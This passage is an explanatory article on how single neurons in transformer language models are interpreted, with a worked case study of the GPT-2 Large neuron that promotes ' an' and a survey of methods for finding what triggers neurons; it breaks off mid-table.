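# How single neurons and activations in transformer language models are interpreted, with a worked example

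## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what does its activation measure?

Neuron interpretation is a branch of AI interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It studies neurons, the smallest working parts of a network, each of which takes in many numbers and puts out one. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Engineers choose how many there are and how they connect, but training on text sets the numbers that determine what each one responds to. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained network to find out what a given neuron does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The paper's practical motivation is that people keep finding abilities in language models,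 some of them troubling, years after training ended.

Some neurons' roles can be described in a short phrase. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 Large, a model OpenAI released in 2019, makes the model more likely to predict the word "an". Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In both cases, a description only makes sense if you know the arithmetic the neuron takes part in, which is fairly simple.

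### From a token to a prediction

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta often used in neuron research, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given a passage, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

To process the last token of "The capital of France is", the model first looks up the embedding of "is", a list of numbers learned in training. In the 8B model the list has 4,096 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token position and that every later layer reads from and adds to. At this point the vector holds little beyond the identity of the token "is". A transformer with no layers would have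 to predict the next token from that alone, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it could do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The layers come in blocks, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and each block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions. It works out how much the current position should draw on each earlier one, and adds a transformed mixture of the earlier vectors to the current vector. This is how anything about "capital" and "France" reaches the position of "is". The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network" or FFN) then processes every position separately. It takes the vector at one position, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the same vector. The neurons are inside the MLP layer. Since both parts only ever add, the vector at the end of the last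 block is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

To turn the final vector into a prediction, the model takes its dot product with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is the token's logit, or score. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities that sum to one. When studying neurons, it is useful to know that if a token's logit rises by d while the other logits stay the same, its odds (the probability that it comes next, divided by the probability that it does not) are multiplied by e^d.

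The model rescales the residual vector before each layer and again before the unembedding, a step called normalisation. In the formulas below, x is the vector after rescaling. The final rescaling matters more because its size depends on everything else in the vector, so a neuron's effect on a logit is only approximately independent of the other neurons' activations.

### One neuron, with numbers

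Inside the MLP layer there is an intermediate list of numbers, typically about four times as long as the residual vector. Each entry in that list is a neuron, and its value for the current token is the neuron's activation. In GPT-2 and other older models, the neurons are ungated:

a = GELU(w_in · x + b)

Here w_in is the neuron's list of input weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a constant called the bias. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The neuron adds a · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is its list of output weights. The MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant.

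In this invented example, the residual stream has three numbers instead of thousands. Let x = (2, −1, 1), w_in = (0.5, −0.5, 1) and b = −0.5. The dot product is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the bias reduces this to 2.0. GELU turns this into an activation of about 1.95. With w_out = (0, 1, −1), the neuron adds (0, 1.95, −1.95) to the residual stream. Ignoring the final normalisation, this raises the logit of a token with unembedding vector (0, 2, 0) by 2 × 1.95, or about 3.9. If the other logits are unchanged, the token's odds are multiplied by about 50, which would raise a probability of 1 percent to about 33 percent.

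The same activation lowers the logits of other tokens. A token with the unembedding vector (0, 0, 2) would have its logit reduced by 3.9. If x had been (−2, 1, −1), the input sum would have been −3 and the activation about −0.004, so the neuron would have contributed almost nothing to any token's logit.

The weights are fixed after training, so a is the only part that varies from token to token. It measures both how well the vector at this position matches the pattern in w_in and what multiple of w_out the neuron adds to the residual stream. It does not measure how certain the model is, and it has no natural unit.

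### Gated neurons and polarity

Most current models have a neuron with two sets of input weights:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU, also called Swish, is a curve very similar to GELU. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, OLMo and Yi families, and all 12 have gated neurons, though Gemma uses GELU instead of SiLU. Both dot products are taken with the same input vector. The gate dot product determines whether the neuron is on. When it is strongly positive, the neuron's activation is a scaled copy of the up dot product, with the same sign. A gated neuron's activation can therefore be as strongly negative as it can be positive, whereas an ungated GELU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17.

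Some invented readings show the range:

| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| −6 | 1.5 | −0.02 |

With the output weights of the earlier example, the neuron in the second row would subtract 2.6 times those weights. This would lower the logit of the token it promoted before by about 5.3 and divide that token's odds by about 200. In the third row, the gate is negative but still lets a small amount through. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which a negative gate can't be treated as fully closed.

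The sign of a gated neuron's activation is its polarity, and the two polarities can have quite different triggers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) analyzes a neuron whose gate opens in contexts of negation and whose up weights correspond to the concept of positive versus negative. On program code with comparison and minus signs, the gate and up readings are both positive, and the activation reaches +2.76. On a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", the up reading is negative, and the activation is −4.53. The triggers are sometimes closer in meaning. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues show a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates positively on phrases like "east coast" and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

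A single description per neuron would blur such cases, so Choi and colleagues collected examples for each polarity separately and wrote two descriptions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two units because, at high activations, its two polarities respond to nearly perpendicular directions. The positive direction is roughly the sum of the neuron's gate and up weights, and the negative direction is roughly their difference. Some neuron names also include the polarity, such as "L23/N8079−" for neuron 8079 in layer 23 at negative polarity.

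However, which side counts as positive is an arbitrary result of training. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both w_up and w_out does not change the neuron's behaviour. Similarly, doubling w_up and halving w_out doubles every activation without changing the model's output. An activation of 3 in one neuron is therefore not comparable with a 3 in another unless one also accounts for the lengths of their output vectors.

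The largest models are mostly mixture-of-experts models, a design that *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls the dominant choice for scaling. Many smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each expert has gated neurons of the usual form. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) writes one neuron's contribution as p · a · w_out. The added factor p is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert, and it is zero when the router does not pick that expert. A neuron can therefore contribute nothing either because its pattern is absent or because its expert was not picked.

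*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters that widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them between layers. Each layer receives a single vector of ordinary width, so the formula for a neuron still applies, but the neuron's output reaches the logits less directly than in the plain sum above.

### Why the neuron's axes are special

A list of neuron activations is a point in space, and any set of axes can describe that point. There is a reason to use the neurons as axes: the nonlinear function in the formula, GELU or SiLU, acts on each neuron's number separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes.

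If two ungated neurons have input sums of 2 and −2, GELU gives 1.95 and −0.05, so the first is on and the second is off. Turning the axes by 45 degrees before applying GELU gives the same point coordinates of 2.83 and 0. GELU leaves both almost unchanged, and turning the axes back gives about 2.0 and −2.0. The second neuron is now strongly negative instead of off, so the layer's output depends on which axes GELU is applied along. Elhage and colleagues call axes like the original ones a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with them.

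Unlike an MLP neuron, a single entry of the residual stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction in the same space. If every residual vector were rotated, and every embedding, input weight, output weight and unembedding vector were rotated to match, all the dot products would stay the same, and so would the activations and logits. Researchers therefore speak of neurons in the MLP layer and of directions in the residual stream.

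In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. For the same layer and inputs, the sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were entries of the MLP layer's output, after multiplication by the output weights. This result fits the account above, and Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

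In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream are not quite as interchangeable as the theory predicts. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at a typical layer. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. These models predicted text as well as the original did, without the outliers in the stream, so a transformer doesn't need special coordinates. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if the parameters are rotated before training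 and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent yields the same model as without the rotation, while Adam yields a different one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reported that the signs of single residual coordinates correlate with recognisable concepts, as do the signs of gated neurons.

A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand what a neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues gave several reasons to expect readable neurons in language models, but admitted that they had found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about attention.

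### Three questions about any neuron

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, 458,752 in all. Each neuron has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers, and together these weights make up about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. The model computes a new activation for every neuron at each token in a passage.

A researcher can ask what makes any one of these neurons fire, what it does when it fires, and whether the model's behaviour depends on it. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes the usual way to answer the first question, which is to look for the input that produces the strongest activation. The effect of firing depends on w_out and on how later layers process the result. No rule ties the input weights to the output weights, so a neuron might fire on legal prose and promote digits. Even a neuron with a clear trigger and a clear effect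 may be dispensable if a dozen others do the same work. Testing whether the model depends on a neuron requires changing its activation and observing the output.

Arora and colleagues did all of this for L23/N8079−. According to an automatically generated description, it activates on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They grouped it with neurons that appear to make the model name a capital. Then they scaled this one activation to between zero and twice its normal value for 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the questions, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

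## How is one neuron read from start to finish?

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large makes the model more likely to write "an". Miller and Neo (2023), in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, describe how they found it, in a project that began at a 48-hour hackathon. (The slip in the title is a pun.)

GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. It is far weaker than current models but good to learn on. OpenAI published the weights, and the model runs on an ordinary laptop, so anyone can repeat every step. Its neurons are also ungated, so each has only one polarity to explain. Later sections show the same steps on current models.

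### The puzzle and the prompt

English puts "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, even when the spelling suggests otherwise, as in "an hour" and "a university". GPT-2 writes one token at a time, so it has to produce the article before the word that determines it. Miller and Neo wanted to know how the model gets this right.

They first needed a prompt that made the model predict " an" (in GPT-2 the leading space is part of the token). This was surprisingly hard, and they gave up on GPT-2 Small before succeeding with GPT-2 Large. They suspected that smaller models default to " a" because it is more common. *Automated Postediting of Documents* reports that in 40 megabytes of Wall Street Journal text, "a" made up 28.2 percent of all grammatical articles and "an" 4.6 percent. A model that always predicted "a" where either word was due would be right about six times in seven.

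Recent small models do this. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in over 80 percent of the cases where "an" was correct.

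Miller and Neo's prompt is "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gives " an" a 64 percent probability of coming next. Without the first sentence, the model makes other predictions, such as "up". Miller and Neo also wrote a version with "lemon" in place of "apple", for which the model prefers " a". Because the two versions differ only in that word, any difference in the model's preference between " a" and " an" must come from it.

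They measured this preference with the logit difference, the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". The probability of " an" divided by the probability of " a" equals e raised to the logit difference. On the apple prompt, " a" can have at most the remaining 36 percent of the probability, so the logit difference must be at least ln(64/36), or about 0.58.

The logit difference is useful because it stays the same when a component raises both logits equally, for example by making an indefinite article more likely without favoring " a" or " an". But it doesn't show whether a component raises " an" or lowers " a", so Miller and Neo had to look at the neuron's weights to find out which one the neuron did.

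### Reading the prediction at every layer

Miller and Neo first used the logit lens to find where in the model the preference for " an" arises. A transformer normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding only to the final residual vector. The logit lens also applies them to the residual vector at earlier layers, which gives a full set of logits for every layer.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on the largest GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers tended to give words of the right kind, and the guesses then converged on the model's final answer. For example, the intermediate guesses for the word after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive".

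This could fail, because a model could in principle store its information in different coordinates at every layer. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly doesn't. Each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same unless training pushes them to change. GPT-style models are also usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

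On the apple prompt, Miller and Neo found that the logit difference jumped sharply just after the MLP in layer 31. A reader estimated from their plot that the jump was about 1.5, enough to multiply the ratio between the two probabilities by about 4.5. At earlier layers, the difference was often negative, so " a" was ahead. Miller and Neo guessed that much of the computation in those layers goes into predicting an indefinite article, which favours " a" because it is more common.

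The logit lens works better in some models and layers than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed a passage for which the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model. The tuned lens, a version with a trained correction, gave interpretable predictions before that layer. This is less of a worry for a jump so close to the end of GPT-2 Large.

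A more serious limitation is that the lens only reads activations. According to *PatchLens* (2026), it shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses. Later layers can overwrite a token that is ahead at layer 10 and rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls the lens correlational rather than causal. Miller and Neo had to intervene in the model to find out whether the choice of " an" depends on layer 31.

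### Patching layers, then neurons

They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It has four steps:

1. Run the apple prompt and save the activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run the lemon prompt, on which the model prefers " a". This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the lemon prompt again, but replace one layer's output with the output saved from the apple run. The later layers then compute their results from the altered residual stream.
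4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved back towards its value in the clean run.

The result is usually a proportion:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here each term is a logit difference. Suppose it is 1 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1 after patching. The patch has moved it by 2, half of the 4-point gap between the two runs, so the recovery is 50 percent. A recovery of zero means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and a negative one means it pushed the model further towards " a". A recovery of 50 percent doesn't mean that the model has switched its answer, since " a" is still ahead after patching in this example.

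Miller and Neo patched every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time. The attention results suggested that layer 26 moves information about "apple" to the position of "picked", from which the model predicts the article.

MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 probably has little to do with articles. Miller and Neo quote a guess by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 acts as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers mostly get the token's identity from its output. If so, restoring layer 0's output at the position of "lemon" has nearly the same effect as changing the word back to "apple".

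That left layer 31. An MLP layer's neurons all compute their activations from the same input vector and do not feed into one another, so patching one leaves the others unchanged. Miller and Neo patched layer 31's 5,120 neurons one at a time. Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50 percent of the logit difference, compared with 49 percent for restoring the whole layer.

Patching one neuron can do as well as patching the layer that contains it because the layer's output is a sum whose terms can have opposite signs. Patching the whole layer changes all 5,120 activations at once, and some of the changes favour " an" while others favour " a". If neuron 892 contributes 50 points, a hundred other neurons together contribute 20 and another hundred together contribute −21, the total is 49. Such contributions are only approximately additive, because the later layers and the final normalisation respond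 to the sum as a whole. The result therefore implies only that the other neurons' effects roughly cancel out on this pair of prompts, not that those neurons do nothing. Miller and Neo more bluntly call the rest of the layer "entirely unhelpful".

Another discrepancy is that patching layer 31 recovered only half of the difference, although the logit lens suggested that this layer was almost entirely responsible for the prediction. Miller and Neo weren't sure why. They suggested that a later MLP layer might add a lot to the logit of " a" in the lemon run, whatever happens in layer 31.

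Part of the answer may be that the two methods measure different things. The logit lens shows everything layer 31 adds in the apple run. Patching captures only the part that differs between the apple and lemon runs, and it leaves every route that bypasses layer 31 with its values from the lemon run.

### From one prompt to ten million tokens

All of this evidence comes from one pair of prompts. A reader asked whether Miller and Neo had tried many simple tasks and reported only the one that worked. They replied that this was the first thing they had investigated, but agreed that patching could show only that the neuron mattered for this prompt, so they had also looked at its behaviour on other text.

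They began with neuron 892's top-activating examples, the passages on which its activation is highest. Nanda's website Neuroscope lists these for neurons in GPT-2 and other models. The neuron fired most strongly on tokens just before " an".

This neuron fires one token before "an", when the model is about to predict the word. A neuron that fired on "an" itself would be detecting something already in the text. Nanda, who also judged the hackathon, wrote in his feedback on the original entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, that its summary undersold the result. He thought predicting the word was "much cooler", but the summary described the neuron as encoding "an", which could be taken to mean that it fires on the word.

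Neuroscope shows only the 20 examples that activate the neuron most strongly, and the neuron might behave differently at lower activations. Miller and Neo therefore ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text from the Pile, a large public dataset. At each token, they recorded the neuron's activation and whether " an" was the model's top prediction. They then grouped the activations into bins 0.2 wide and calculated how often " an" was the top prediction in each bin.

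The proportion rose with the activation, and above about 10, " an" was almost always the top prediction. The curve was somewhat noisy. Miller and Neo suggested this may be because other parts of the model also promote " an", or because other tokens' logits sometimes rise along with it.

The same data showed why a suitable prompt had been so hard to find. The word " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the text, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. Miller and Neo concluded that the model systematically under-predicts it. But the counts probably make the shortfall look larger than it is. If the model gives " a" a probability of 40 percent and " an" 35 percent, the case isn't counted as a prediction of " an". Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would rank a rarer alternative first less often than that alternative occurs.

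### What the output weights add

The plot shows that neuron 892 is active when the model predicts " an". To see how the neuron affects that prediction, Miller and Neo looked at its output weights. A neuron's direct effect on a token's logit is its activation times the dot product of its output weights and the token's unembedding vector. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so the dot product can be calculated from the neuron's output weights and the embedding of " an".

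Miller and Neo call this dot product the neuron's congruence with the token. It was far higher for " an" than for comparison tokens such as " any" and " had". Only a few tokens in the whole vocabulary were clear outliers, including " an" and its variants " An", "An" and "an". The neuron therefore roughly adds the embedding of " an" to the residual stream. The patching result alone would also have been consistent with other mechanisms, such as lowering the logit of " a" or writing something that caused a neuron in a later layer to promote " an".

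One reader asked why they hadn't used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They answered that length matters here. If two neurons' output weight vectors point in the same direction but one is 100 times longer, the neuron with the longer vector has 100 times the effect on the logit for the same activation.

A neuron's effect on a token's logit depends as much on its activation as on its congruence with the token. A neuron with a congruence of 2 and an activation of 1 adds 2 to the logit, while one with a congruence of 1 and an activation of 5 adds 5. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone which neuron adds most to a token's logit in a given passage. Neuron 892 had by far the highest congruence with " an" in the model, but a few others also had fairly high congruence, and Miller and Neo thought these might account for some of the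 noise in their plot.

Since congruence depends only on the weights, they could also use it to search for similar neurons without running the model on any text. For each token, they found the neuron with the highest congruence and measured its lead over the runner-up. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 had an unusually large lead for " though". But when they repeated the 10-million-token test, the curve was much messier than for " an".

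The neuron's top-activating examples showed why. It promotes " however" as well as " though", so the test counted a failure whenever the neuron fired and " however" ranked highest. The neuron had a clear role, but the test was designed for a neuron that promotes a single token.

Miller and Neo then kept only pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match. They ranked these pairs by multiplying the neuron's lead over other neurons for that token by the token's lead over other tokens for that neuron. The five highest-ranked pairs all showed a strong relationship between activation and prediction.

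| Neuron | Tokens it promotes | Relationship between activation and top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 892 | " an" and variants such as " An" | Clear, with some noise |
| Layer 28, neuron 1921 | " though" and " however" | Messy when tested for " though" alone |
| Layer 33, neuron 4142 | "i" | Strong |
| Layer 34, neuron 4549 | "an" without the leading space | Strong |

The five pairs were chosen from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens because they are extreme, so they are weak evidence of how many neurons behave this way. The search also found neuron 3354 in layer 35, which had very high congruence with a set of strange tokens. Miller and Neo tentatively attribute this to hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional spaces to be close to many others. If they are right, a high dot product with a token may not reveal anything specific about that token.

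They were also careful about the method in general, and answered "We don't know" when asked whether congruence measures how much a neuron predicts a token. A token's logit can also come from attention or from many less congruent neurons acting together, and later layers can cancel out what a neuron adds.

### What switches the neuron on

None of this explains why neuron 892 fires after "apple tree and picked" and not after "lemon tree and picked". In his feedback on the hackathon entry, Nanda suggested studying what in the layer's input makes the neuron fire. When a reader of the later post asked about this, Miller and Neo said they had looked into it briefly. They had calculated the dot product between the residual stream and the neuron's input weights at each layer, to see when the pattern that activates the neuron builds up.

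The build-up began around layer 16. They did not pursue it, partly because no single layer stood out as responsible. The dot product also rose sharply after the MLP of layer 31, when the neuron had already fired. They explained that the neuron's input weights, like its output weights, are aligned with the embedding of " an", though less closely, so the neuron's output resembles the pattern it responds to.

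Miller and Neo concluded that the neuron is at least partly a signal booster, meaning it fires when the residual stream already contains some of the " an" direction and adds more of it. If so, layers before layer 31 also contribute to the choice of article. The logit lens results are compatible with this, because " an" can grow in the stream over many layers while " a" remains ahead.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, examined the input side for a larger group of neurons. They call neurons whose output weights closely match one token's embedding "next-token neurons", with neuron 892 as the main example. In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the highest congruence and looked for the attention heads that activate them. An attention layer has several heads, and each head moves information between positions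 in its own way and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

The residual stream is a sum, so its dot product with a neuron's input weights splits into one part for each head, if we ignore normalisation. Neo and colleagues call each part the head's attribution score. They counted a head as active on a passage if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

For each neuron, they collected the 20 passages with the highest activations from a set of 10,000. They then removed text from the start of each passage for as long as the neuron kept at least 80 percent of its activation. This reduced one full news article to "while baseball stadiums can come and", which was enough to activate a neuron for " go".

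Some attention heads activated a neuron only in particular phrases. One head activated a neuron for " as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". A neuron for " number" was activated by one head in rankings, as in "debuted at number one", and by another in identification numbers, as in "mobile number". So different heads can activate the same neuron in different contexts.

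It is less clear how common this is. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then had it predict the head's activity on new passages from the description alone. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Randomly chosen neurons from the same layers scored 0.558, so next-token neurons were only slightly easier to explain.

Neo and colleagues also set individual attention heads to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on passages where the head was active than where it was inactive. The difference was statistically clear, but the drops were small. They suggest that other heads may do the same job, or take it over when one is removed.

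Their published examples do not include neuron 892, so its inputs remain unexplained. Work on newer models suggests what kind of information might reach it. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 chooses "an". They used learned features, which are units found by training a second network on the model's activations. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and they fed into other features that promote "an".

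When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero, "an" became less likely, but prompts that called for "a" were hardly affected. The effect was much weaker when they prevented the other features from responding, so the planned word influences the article largely through intermediate units. Neuron 892 could be such a unit in GPT-2 Large.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using passages on which the model correctly predicted both the article and the next word. They trained a linear map to predict the word after the article from the residual vector just before the article. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions up to about 90 percent of the time.

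Kim and Lee also found a direction in the models' token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. In Llama, it correctly classified all 41 test words whose spelling is misleading, such as "hour" and "university". They then shifted the residual vector before the article along the corresponding direction. At the most effective layers, this reversed 84 to 90 percent of the models' choices between "a" and "an".

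These results make it plausible that GPT-2 Large also predicts "apple" in advance and uses its initial sound to choose the article. But neither study examined that model, and Kim and Lee acknowledge they did not identify the exact computations.

### How far the evidence goes

The best-supported claims about neuron 892 concern its output. On one pair of prompts, restoring its activation alone moved the model's preference halfway from " a" back to " an", so the neuron has a causal effect there. The weights show that it can do this by adding directly to the logit of " an". Nanda considered the patching results the main convincing part of the hackathon entry and the rest weaker evidence.

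He also objected to a test in the entry that was labelled ablation but reversed the sign of the activation instead of setting it to zero. GELU neurons are never strongly negative in normal use, so a strongly negative value might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the neuron's role. He recommended replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another input chosen at random.

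The evidence from 10 million tokens is a correlation, and the neuron's input weights are a reason to be cautious about it. If the neuron fires when the residual stream already points towards " an", its activation would track the prediction to some extent even if the neuron contributed nothing. We also cannot tell from the data how many of the 1,500 predictions of " an" relied on this neuron. To find out, we would need to remove the neuron on ordinary text and count how many of those predictions disappear, which Miller and Neo did not do.

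They also did not trace what makes the neuron activate differently for apples and lemons, and said they still had no full answer to their original question of how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The evidence supports describing neuron 892 as promoting " an", but does not show that the model makes the choice there.

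## What makes a neuron fire?

Feucht and Bau trace the search for a neuron's top-activating examples back to Dumitru Erhan's 2009 work on image networks. Erhan started from a random image and adjusted it in small steps until it activated a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Words can't be adjusted in small steps, so researchers who study language models mostly search existing text instead.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) divides any interpretation of neurons into the inputs that researchers show the model and a rule that turns the resulting activations into a statement about each neuron. Researchers choose both, and either choice can produce a misleading description.

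### Collecting and reading the passages

Recording every neuron's activation in Llama 3.1 8B over 20 million tokens of text would produce about 9 trillion numbers. Programs therefore usually keep only a running list of each neuron's top-activating examples, along with summary figures such as its average activation.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on slightly more than 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts. This took about five days on one graphics processor. They kept 16 texts per list and counted each text only once, so that one text with many high activations couldn't fill a list.

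Choi and colleagues used a much larger collection for Llama 3.1 8B. The version they studied is a chat model first trained on web pages, so they combined a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. They cut everything into pieces of at most 95 tokens and ranked the pieces by their highest activation. Short pieces take little compute to process, but they can't reveal a neuron that responds only after several hundred tokens of context.

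Someone then has to work out what the passages have in common. It helps to mark the tokens on which the activation is high, because the activation may have nothing to do with a passage's topic. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the passages include an all-caps notice to shareholders, a Russian answer about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The description that best predicted the neuron's activations on other passages was a list of word fragments, including "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ". The shareholders' notice contains "ABLE", the bug report contains "NOTABUG" and the Italian sentence contains "stabilito".

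A gated neuron needs a separate list for each polarity, because a single list sorted from highest to lowest puts the strongest negative activations at the bottom, below millions of tokens on which the neuron was almost inactive.

For example, one neuron responds positively to "east coast" and negatively to the Pacific Northwest. Its positive list includes a request for ski routes in the "eastern sierra", a sentence about beers from the "east coast" and a timestamp ending in "-0500", the East Coast's UTC offset in winter. Its negative list includes passages about a trip to Portland, new homes in Kent, Washington, salmon fishing in Puget Sound and a view of the Strait of Juan de Fuca.

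This neuron may represent a scale from the West Coast to the East Coast, or its positive side may have more to do with the word "east" than with a location, since the Eastern Sierra is in California. A handful of passages isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Someone who had only the positive list would have no reason to think of Portland or Puget Sound.

### Common kinds of neuron

Reading lists by hand is slow, so some researchers have written automatic tests for particular triggers and applied them to every neuron in a model. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) surveyed Meta's 2022 OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their neurons are ungated and use the ReLU activation function, which turns every negative number into exactly zero, so each neuron is either on or off at each token.

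In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons stayed at zero across over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were in the first half of the model. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their text.

Other neurons in the first half responded to a single word. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it was on at least 95 percent of the time when one of a small group of tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of the times it was on. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 percent of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. The tokens in a group were mostly variants of the same word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Each layer detected mostly different tokens from the layers below it, so together the layers covered more than 10,000 tokens. Voita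 and colleagues also found neurons for particular sequences of two or three tokens, and these too were more common in larger models.

A third group responded to a token's position in the text, regardless of content. Voita and colleagues found these neurons by calculating the mutual information between activation and position, which measures how much knowing a token's position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is on. In the smallest model, ten neurons in the second layer were each on only in certain ranges of positions. Together they covered all 2,048 positions, and none was redundant. The larger models had no neurons with this precise, repeating pattern, though some depended on position more loosely. Top-activating examples would be a poor way to find position neurons, because the passages may have no content in common.

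Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, guessed that a neuron is more likely to have a clear meaning if it reappears when the same model is trained from different random starting weights. They ran five such copies of GPT-2 Medium on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer together, to see how much of the match depended on individual neurons.

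Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3 percent, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal. Most of them are usually inactive but occasionally fire strongly, as one would expect of a neuron with a specific trigger.

To sort them, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred tests. Each one labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether the previous token contains a comma, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains:

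score = 1 − (variance within the two groups) / (total variance)

The variance within the groups is an average weighted by group size. Suppose 5 percent of tokens follow a comma, and a neuron's activation averages 3 on those tokens and 0 on all others, with a variance of 0.1 in each group. The total variance is then about 0.53, and the score is 1 − 0.1/0.53, or about 0.81. A score of 1 would mean the label explains the activation completely.

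| Trigger | Example | Further findings |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | The word "on" | The most common kind, mostly in the first two layers |
| A single letter | A letter by itself and, less strongly, tokens that start with it | Found for 18 of the 26 letters |
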